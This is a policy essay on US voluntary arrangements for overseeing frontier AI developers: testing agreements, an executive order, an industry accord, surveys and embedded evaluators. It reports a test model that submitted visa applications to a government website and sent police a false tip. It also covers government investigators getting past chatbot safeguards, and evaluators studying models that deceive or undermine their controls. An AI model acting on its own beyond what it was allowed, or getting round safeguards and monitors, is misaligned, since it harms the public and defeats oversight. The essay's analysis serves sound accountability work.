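CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 the department announced a similar agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then the office had carried out more than 40 evaluations.

Under the May agreement, the three companies would submit new models before release, and government scientists would look for hacking risks, military misuse and other dangers to national security. The department soon removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the link first returned an error message and then led to CAISI's site, which had only general information about its work. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change.

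The agreement itself seems to have survived. In July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But without the announcement, outsiders would find it harder to show that a company had broken its word. If Microsoft released a model without submitting it, critics would have to rely on old press reports of what Microsoft had promised.

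The Next Web reports that some federal officials doubted the government should have early access at all, because foreign spies might target it. The worry is reasonable, since an office with access to unreleased models from five developers is a more attractive target than any single developer.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creating a second route to early access. It requires the government to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model".

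A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals have anything as powerful.

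Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that allowed three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. A month may be enough to run automated hacking tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. If that result comes in the last week, there is no time to check whether the company's repairs worked.

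The order defines covered models only by their hacking ability, while Biden's order also covered biology. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

The order also doesn't call for companies to share the results of their own tests. If a developer's engineers discovered over four months that a model sometimes hides its mistakes from them, government testers looking for hacking skills for 30 days could easily miss this. BIS's proposed rule would have required red-team results. The detailed framework for carrying out Trump's order might also call for such results, but the government has not published it.

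### A framework that only some companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington. Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

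The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. British officials were particularly interested in the last question after the White House asked companies in September to delay giving models to AISI.

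There are good reasons to keep the NSA's tests secret. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. A published threshold might also help foreign governments work out which hacking abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, including how long a review usually takes, whether testers get a version of the model without safeguards, and what happens if they find something dangerous.

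On 9 September, 28 organisations made this distinction in a letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some parts of the framework might have to stay confidential but asked for its standards, requirements and structure to be made public. They argued that secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress without information it needs to write laws. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had opposed BIS's compulsory reports, so a group can favour voluntary reporting and still want the terms to be public.

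The argument about smaller developers is plausible but harder to judge. Some small companies attended the August meeting, and any developer can ask whether its model is covered. But unlike OpenAI, a start-up that has never seen the framework cannot plan its release around it.

### An accord with four layers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. The White House responded with another voluntary arrangement, a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Microsoft had joined the May testing agreement.

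Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on hacking, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
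- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is roughly how a bank organises its risk management, and a sensible way to run a company. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send anything to the government. An auditor could find that a developer's biology tests were useless without any government official hearing about it.

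The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor them, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines at first either, but officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They would have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date.

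The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have finished the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditors help write demanding standards, but they would then be less independent when judging whether those standards are adequate. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract with an auditor by the end of the month.

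### "Not optional"

The administration sounded much stricter about accidents. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. The task force's leaders said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

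Anthropic had just told the government about some incidents of its own. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and the model had not hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, so the government learned of the first application roughly five months after the model submitted it. For most of that time, Anthropic did not know about it either. A duty to report incidents immediately would not shorten the time before discovery unless the company also had to look for them.

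The task force's instruction has a weak legal basis. Its statement cites no law, and Curi and colleagues note that it doesn't make clear what would happen to a company that didn't comply. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but none of the accord's four layers involves reporting incidents to the government. The statement also doesn't define an incident or set a time limit in hours, whereas New York's law will give developers 72 hours.

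The administration could have made at least some reporting compulsory, for example by having BIS order every developer under section 705 to list its incidents since January. The task force instead gave an order without using a power to enforce it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) still calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, six days after telling companies to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks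 (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Stated penalty for refusing | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Access to new models for testing | None | Press reports of the May agreement, after the department removed its announcement |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access to models that are good at hacking | None | The order, but not the framework |
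| September accord | No reports, since auditors answer to the company's board | None | The two-page text |
| October instruction | Notice of incidents | None, though the task force calls reporting an obligation | The task force's statement |

### How voluntary is voluntary?

Trump's June order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Yet in the same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market.

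The two actions are legally compatible because the order leaves intact any authority that other laws give to government departments, and export controls rest on separate legislation. But a developer reading the order in July would have known that the government could take a model off the market even without a licensing system. Taking part in voluntary testing did not guarantee protection from this, as Anthropic had had an agreement with the government's testers since 2024.

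Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, and a government review would delay the release by ten days. Cooperating would cost the developer $100 million. If it refuses, the government might restrict the model for 60 days, which would cost $600 million. Even though no law requires a review, the developer does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance of a restriction is higher than one in six.

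Conner describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system. The term describes the pressure on companies better than it describes their legal position. A company that needs a licence must wait for the government's approval, but an American developer may release its model without approval and take the risk. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, but this is not good evidence that the June controls frightened developers, because OpenAI had agreed to early testing two years earlier.

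This kind of pressure is also better at securing access than honest answers. If a company's own tests show that a model is unusually good at hacking, the company may fear that disclosing the result will lead to export controls. It has less reason to hide the result if government testers are likely to find it anyway, but they are unlikely to find everything.

Promises can also become legally enforceable. The FTC can take action against a company that deceives its customers, which could include publicly promising an independent audit and not carrying it out. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise only what it can later prove it did, and to prefer words like "aim to". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another vice chair of the task force.

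### Speed, candour and flexibility

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. The government was reviewing GPT-5.6 within about five weeks of the June order, helped by an agreement it already had. By contrast, BIS proposed its quarterly reports in September 2024, almost a year after Biden's order, and never received one. Companies also have no reason to sue over a request they can refuse, and the arrangements don't depend on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act.

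The voluntary arrangements are also easier to change. The NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without proposing a new rule and waiting for comments. The threshold is also based on what a model can do, as critics of BIS's computing threshold had wanted.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. One argument for this approach is that companies disclose more to a partner than to a regulator. Anthropic's report about the visa applications gives this argument some support, because the applications had failed and the State Department might never have traced them to a test model if the company had not reported them.

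The task force then publicly described Anthropic's use of government systems as "fraudulent" and warned companies that it would not tolerate delay. Five days later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents about security incidents. The FTC may have prepared the subpoenas long before, and it was right to want the documents. But the next company to find an embarrassing incident will notice that telling one part of the government did not protect these companies from the others.

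Nobody outside the government knows whether it asks every developer the same questions. The OECD's form was vague, but Microsoft and Anthropic received the same one. If CAISI spends two weeks attacking a Google model without safeguards and two days on the public version of an xAI model, the results will not show which is safer. CAISI could solve this by running the same set of tests on every developer's models and adding extra tests for each model. It may already do so, but it has stopped publishing the reports that would show whether it does.

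### Whom the testers answer to

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 a new director lost his job within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was acting director. By then the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

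In October a White House official told *The Information*, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the office.

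Critics fear officials could soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Officials who can act on a finding that a model is dangerous would learn of it sooner, but they could also suppress it.

CAISI's published reports used to provide some protection against this, because outsiders could compare the findings with what the White House did. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI's silence with car safety testing, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. CAISI has more reason to withhold details than those researchers do, because its results could reveal how to build a weapon. It could still publish a short summary for each model, listing the dangers it tested for, how many days it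 spent testing and whether the company fixed the problems it found.

Without such summaries or a public framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House treats companies fairly. In June it restricted two of Anthropic's models, and in July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after working with the government. The administration had already removed Anthropic from a Pentagon contract in a dispute linked to the company's safety restrictions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of this proves favouritism, and Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, but with a published standard the White House could answer the suspicion.

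### Questions from Congress

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials in October about industry's influence on the unpublished framework. Their concern is fair, since companies reviewed a draft that the public has never seen. The government was right to consult developers, who know more than officials about how to test a model. But developers also have an interest in short reviews and narrow questions, and only the framework's text would show whether they got them.

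So far the administration has been able to choose how to respond to these letters, much as a company can with a voluntary request. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and their committee chairs gain the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could demand the framework, CAISI's unpublished reports and the terms of its agreements with developers. The administration might resist, particularly over classified material, and developers could release several generations of models before the courts settled the dispute.

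A subpoena would also reveal only what the government already knows. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the September letter, proposed requiring developers themselves to disclose information. Such a law could cover the information missing from the June order, starting with the results of each company's own tests, and would remain in force after a change of president.

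## Checking developers' answers against other evidence

A government that can't inspect a developer may still be able to check some of its answers. The company may have answered similar questions elsewhere, and anyone can test its public products. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2024 wanted BIS to collect more detailed reports, surveys developers for a public ranking and publishes their answers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, interviewed developers in 2024 and secretly tested four chatbots in 2026. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can see evidence that the public can't.

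### Who answers the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute sends leading AI developers a voluntary survey and gives their answers, with public evidence, to a panel of experts who grade each company's safety practices. The first survey had 85 questions, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Later ones had about 35, mostly on whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. Companies can skip questions, and the institute asks them to leave out confidential information because it publishes the answers in full.

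This table shows how the six companies in the first edition have responded since.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Referred to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Referred to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Referred to public documents | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
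| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer the last two surveys, and Mistral did not answer when the institute added it in 2026. Two of six companies gave substantial answers in 2024, and five of nine did in Summer 2026.

In 2024 the institute took one step off the transparency grade of companies that did not engage with the survey, for example from C to C-. xAI and Zhipu, the only two that answered, got the highest transparency grades, although Anthropic came first overall. The penalty was too small to explain the whole gap in transparency grades between those two and the other companies. It may have encouraged companies to take part later, but it did not stop xAI from dropping out in 2026.

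### Had outsiders tested the model?

The survey asks whether a company commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release, and if so, which ones. It asks separately whether those tests finished before "broad internal deployment", when many teams inside the company can use the model normally.

Four companies have answered the question about timing at least once, and this table gives their answers to both questions.

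| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named its testers, who finished after wide internal use | Same | Same |
| xAI | No outside tests | Did not name its testers, who finished before wide internal use | Did not answer the survey |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not name its testers; some tests finished before wide internal use | Named a state institute; some tests finished before wide internal use | No outside tests |
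| Meta | Did not answer the survey | Did not answer the survey | Named its testers, who finished before wide internal use |

OpenAI gave the same answer about timing in all three editions. In its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company named several organisations that had tested GPT-5.5, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Some testers could use a version without safety training or filters. The longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks.

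OpenAI's answer means many of its employees were using the model before the outside testers had finished, though the tests may have started before the employees' use did. If a tester had discovered in the last week of testing that the model sometimes sabotaged its users' work, the model might already have damaged OpenAI's own software. OpenAI said it had a separate safeguard for this period, a monitoring system that reviews the full conversations of its internal coding agents.

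In Summer 2025, Zhipu ticked the box for having commissioned outside tests, according to the answers published by the Future of Life Institute. It then explained that it "intend[ed] to share" its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. An official who counted only ticked boxes would have recorded this plan as a completed test. In the next edition, Zhipu named CAICT, the state research institute that has tested Chinese models since at least 2025. Whether a state institute counts as independent depends on the reader's concerns.

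Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question about timing blank, but both confirmed that outsiders had tested their models. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had not named the testers, but its Winter 2025 survey answer named three: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Anthropic's 2026 answer about testers mentioned only AISI's cybersecurity tests, but its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 also described AISI's tests for behaviour that might show the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

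The institute also asked whether a written policy required the company to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model was never released. In 2026, OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. Unless a law required a report, a government would therefore depend on OpenAI deciding at the time to tell it.

### The testers xAI did not name

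xAI told the institute in Summer 2025 that it had not commissioned outside tests before release. A few months later it answered that it had. The answers probably concern different models, since the second survey asked about Grok 4 and the first came earlier, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

xAI does not seem to have published the information in its second answer anywhere else. In its Winter 2025 evidence sheet on outside testing, the Future of Life Institute cites only the survey for xAI's claims, but it also cites technical documents for other companies. xAI said its testers had more than five weeks with a version of the model that had no safety training or filters. The form's scale stopped at five weeks, and no other company reported as much time.

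xAI did not name the testers, although the question asked for their names. It said the testers could publish their findings after the company had reviewed them, but readers did not know whose publications to look for, and journalists could not ask the testers whether they really had five weeks.

OpenAI's answers were easier to check because it named METR among the organisations that had tested GPT-5, and METR published its own report. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review. Readers therefore have both accounts, at least for METR's part of the testing.

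xAI also told the institute, in answers the Future of Life Institute published in Winter 2025, that it had no formal risk-management requirements for using models internally. Yet it said its outside testers had finished before wide internal use began. Both could be true, because a company can arrange tests that its rules don't require. But the combination gives an official a good reason to ask for the testers' contract, which would show their names, the dates and the model version.

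The claim still could not be checked from public information in Summer 2026. xAI did not answer that survey, and the institute found that the documentation for the next model it assessed, Grok 4.1, did not specify any outside testers. This does not show that the tests didn't happen. A government with a power like section 705 could settle whether they did by asking xAI one follow-up question.

### A campaigner's grades and a company's words

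The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong limits on AI, and one of its 37 indicators in 2026 reflects that position. The indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could run excellent safety tests and still oppose that policy, so the indicator is better evidence of the company's views on policy than of its testing.

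Outside experts assign the grades, which gives the index some independence from the Future of Life Institute's views. The institute chose seven experts in 2026. Each graded only certain subjects and decided how much weight to give each indicator within them. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much a particular survey answer affected a company's grade.

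The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment in 2026 could reflect either. SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results for Chinese models has the same problem.

The original answers are more useful to a government than the grades, and they can reveal mistakes in the institute's account. In its discussion of the 2026 results, the institute says OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, but the answers it published show that Meta had disclosed this too.

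Another mistake is harder to correct. The 2026 survey asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. The institute seems to have printed Google DeepMind's answer, which discusses Gemini, under OpenAI's name, and OpenAI's real answer does not appear.

The Gemini answer is a good argument for giving companies a comment box. Google DeepMind ticked the option saying that it had changed the model after testing and had described all the changes in its documentation. In the comment box, it explained that the changes were very minor and that its summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. Without the comment, readers would have believed that the documentation described the changes.

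Public answers can also help an official whose own correspondence with a company is secret. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office asked developers how much access they give outside testers. OpenAI had already told the institute that the longest continuous access to GPT-5.5 was more than two weeks but no more than three. If OpenAI told the AI Office that a tester had six weeks with the same model, an official could ask why the answers differed, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as testing that continued after release. Matching answers would show only that OpenAI had been consistent.

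### GAO asks the developers, then tests their products

GAO's first report on how companies develop generative AI, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024), drew on interviews with representatives of several leading developers, the developers' public documents and other research. GAO chose companies known for generative AI that had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

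GAO concluded that developers commonly used benchmark tests, red-teaming and teams of specialists from different fields. It also noted that developers admitted in their own documents that models could give wrong answers or be vulnerable to attacks designed to get round their safeguards. The companies told GAO little about their training data beyond what they had already published.

These interviews were a reasonable way to learn what kinds of tests existed. GAO's summary leaves out which company used which method, how hard the testers tried and what they found, so it can't help an official decide whether a particular model is safe. An interviewer could ask follow-up questions that a written survey might not include, but would still be hearing the company's own account.

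In spring 2026, GAO instead posed as an ordinary user. Its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms that April. GAO devised two scenarios with experts' help, one about national security and the other about economic harm. It randomly assigned the platforms to the scenarios and replaced the platforms' names with letters in the results.

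Each platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators got past them on all four platforms and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. They checked through research and expert interviews that the information was workable. Each platform produced it in less than 12 hours.

GAO also interviewed the four companies, which generally said they would continue to improve safety. According to GAO, the information the platforms provided was not new, but they had compiled it in hours instead of the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. The finding is serious even if each fact was available elsewhere.

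### What a covert test can prove

If a company tells a government that users cannot get past its safeguards, a covert test can disprove the claim with one verified counterexample. In the documents GAO read in 2024, however, the companies acknowledged that attacks might succeed. The 2026 tests therefore confirmed that an admitted weakness still mattered in newer products.

The same result doesn't contradict a company that says its safeguards stop most attempts. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and a user makes 50 independent attempts without losing access, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An official needs to know both how often the safeguard fails on a single attempt and how many attempts a user can make before the company intervenes.

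GAO did not design its work to measure either figure. The work also can't show which company was safest, because each platform faced only one scenario and the published results don't name the platforms. Even when two platforms faced the same scenario, their results might have differed because of how an investigator approached them.

The main advantage of secrecy is that the company can't prepare. A developer that knows officials will test its model might give them an unusually cautious version or watch their accounts more closely. GAO used what a customer would use, and any government could do the same after a model's release without the developer's permission. This makes the method particularly useful to countries where none of the developers are based.

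An ordinary account gives no access to a model that a company uses only internally, or to a version without safeguards. GAO's tests also couldn't show whether a company had already found the same weakness or reported it to officials. If OpenAI told BIS that it had red-teamed a model for three months, a successful covert attack would not show that the claim was false, because three months of honest testing can still miss a weakness.

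The public also had to wait several months after the tests for the results. GAO dated the report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in September, so it was unclear whether the same methods still worked. GAO could repeat the tests on each major release, but checking the results safely takes expert time.

### Letting evaluators inside

Outside tests of a finished model can miss what went wrong while the company was making it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that safety depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't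 check those procedures.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since companies might hire it to do the work. Still, its argument is consistent with OpenAI's repeated answer that outside tests finished after wide internal use had begun. Someone already working inside the company could have examined the model during that period.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some details would help criminals or competitors. METR can examine more of that evidence and publish its conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, though METR had the broadest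 access and publication rights.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the evaluators have described their assignments in some detail.

| Evaluators | Where | Size or length | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Assess risks, with access like an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors |
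| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will look at training, testing and internal use under agreed limits on access, and will study whether people could detect a model reasoning about how to undermine its controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower pilot, in which Transluce staff will work on site and review the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI runs after training a model.

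OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that the evaluators at the company can publish independently, though it can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A short delay could give OpenAI time to fix a dangerous weakness, but after a long one the report might describe a model nobody uses any more.

Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers judge its findings. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no attempts by a model to escape monitoring. Readers would interpret that very differently if OpenAI had provided all the relevant records than if it had refused access to those from the busiest month. Without this right, Apollo might be unable to tell readers about the refusal.

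In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that its agreements with them fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. The accord called only for an outside auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could meet it without giving evaluators that much access.

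### Could they confirm an answer to a government?

Evaluators inside a company could confirm some answers much more reliably than a survey or a covert test can. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its monitoring covered all standard internal uses of its coding agents. An evaluator with a list of those agents and the monitoring logs could check whether any agents were missing from the logs. Apollo's assignment includes internal use, so Apollo may be able to do a similar check if its access allows.

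Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the whole assessment around this kind of check. A developer would state its safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or disprove them. Governments could check survey answers the same way, because those answers are also claims. The method works best when the answers are specific, as with eSafety's questions.

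The current agreements cover only part of what governments ask about. Transluce can judge OpenAI's tests for deception, but its assignment doesn't include the company's biology tests. Apollo's four months will probably end in spring 2027, so Apollo could not confirm an answer about a model that OpenAI starts training that summer.

The evaluators may also never see what the company told the government, since California's quarterly summaries and developers' replies to the EU are not public. METR could write an accurate report on Anthropic without knowing that the company had given the EU a different account. An official who had both documents might notice the difference, but only if METR had covered the same point and Anthropic had not removed it.

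Even with broad access, evaluators have more material than they can read. Suppose a company reports the results of 200 tests, ten of them falsely, and the evaluators check 20 at random against the original records. They have about a two in three chance of finding at least one false result. If the company has falsified only one result, the chance falls to one in ten. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting repeated false reporting than a single false result, which could be for the most alarming test. They also can't detect a test that the company left off the list, so the evaluators would need to search the company's computer records and talk to staff as well.

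The company also chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew their agreements, so an evaluator hoping for a longer contract has a reason to soften its criticism. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index cites a 2025 statement by OpenAI that it offers payment to all its outside testers, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Asked about independence in the 2026 survey, OpenAI listed METR, AISI and CAISI as having no financial ties to it, but did not list Apollo. Payment doesn't make Apollo's findings false, and good evaluators need funding, but a government should know who paid and whether the agreement is up for renewal.

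Illinois will legally require auditors to be independent when its annual audits of developers start in 2028. Under the rules, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor must receive full versions of the documents that the developer published with redactions, and must state whether the developer substantially complied with its obligations.

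An Illinois auditor could see redacted material. But the audit covers only compliance with the law, so it may not reveal a weak test that a vague framework allows. The state's attorney general will receive only a redacted copy of the audit report and might have to ask for the missing details separately.

A government could use evaluators already working inside a company to check the company's answers. It could require the company to show them its completed answers and let them compare those answers with the original records and report any discrepancies to officials in confidence. A voluntary agreement could include the same terms, but the company could refuse them.
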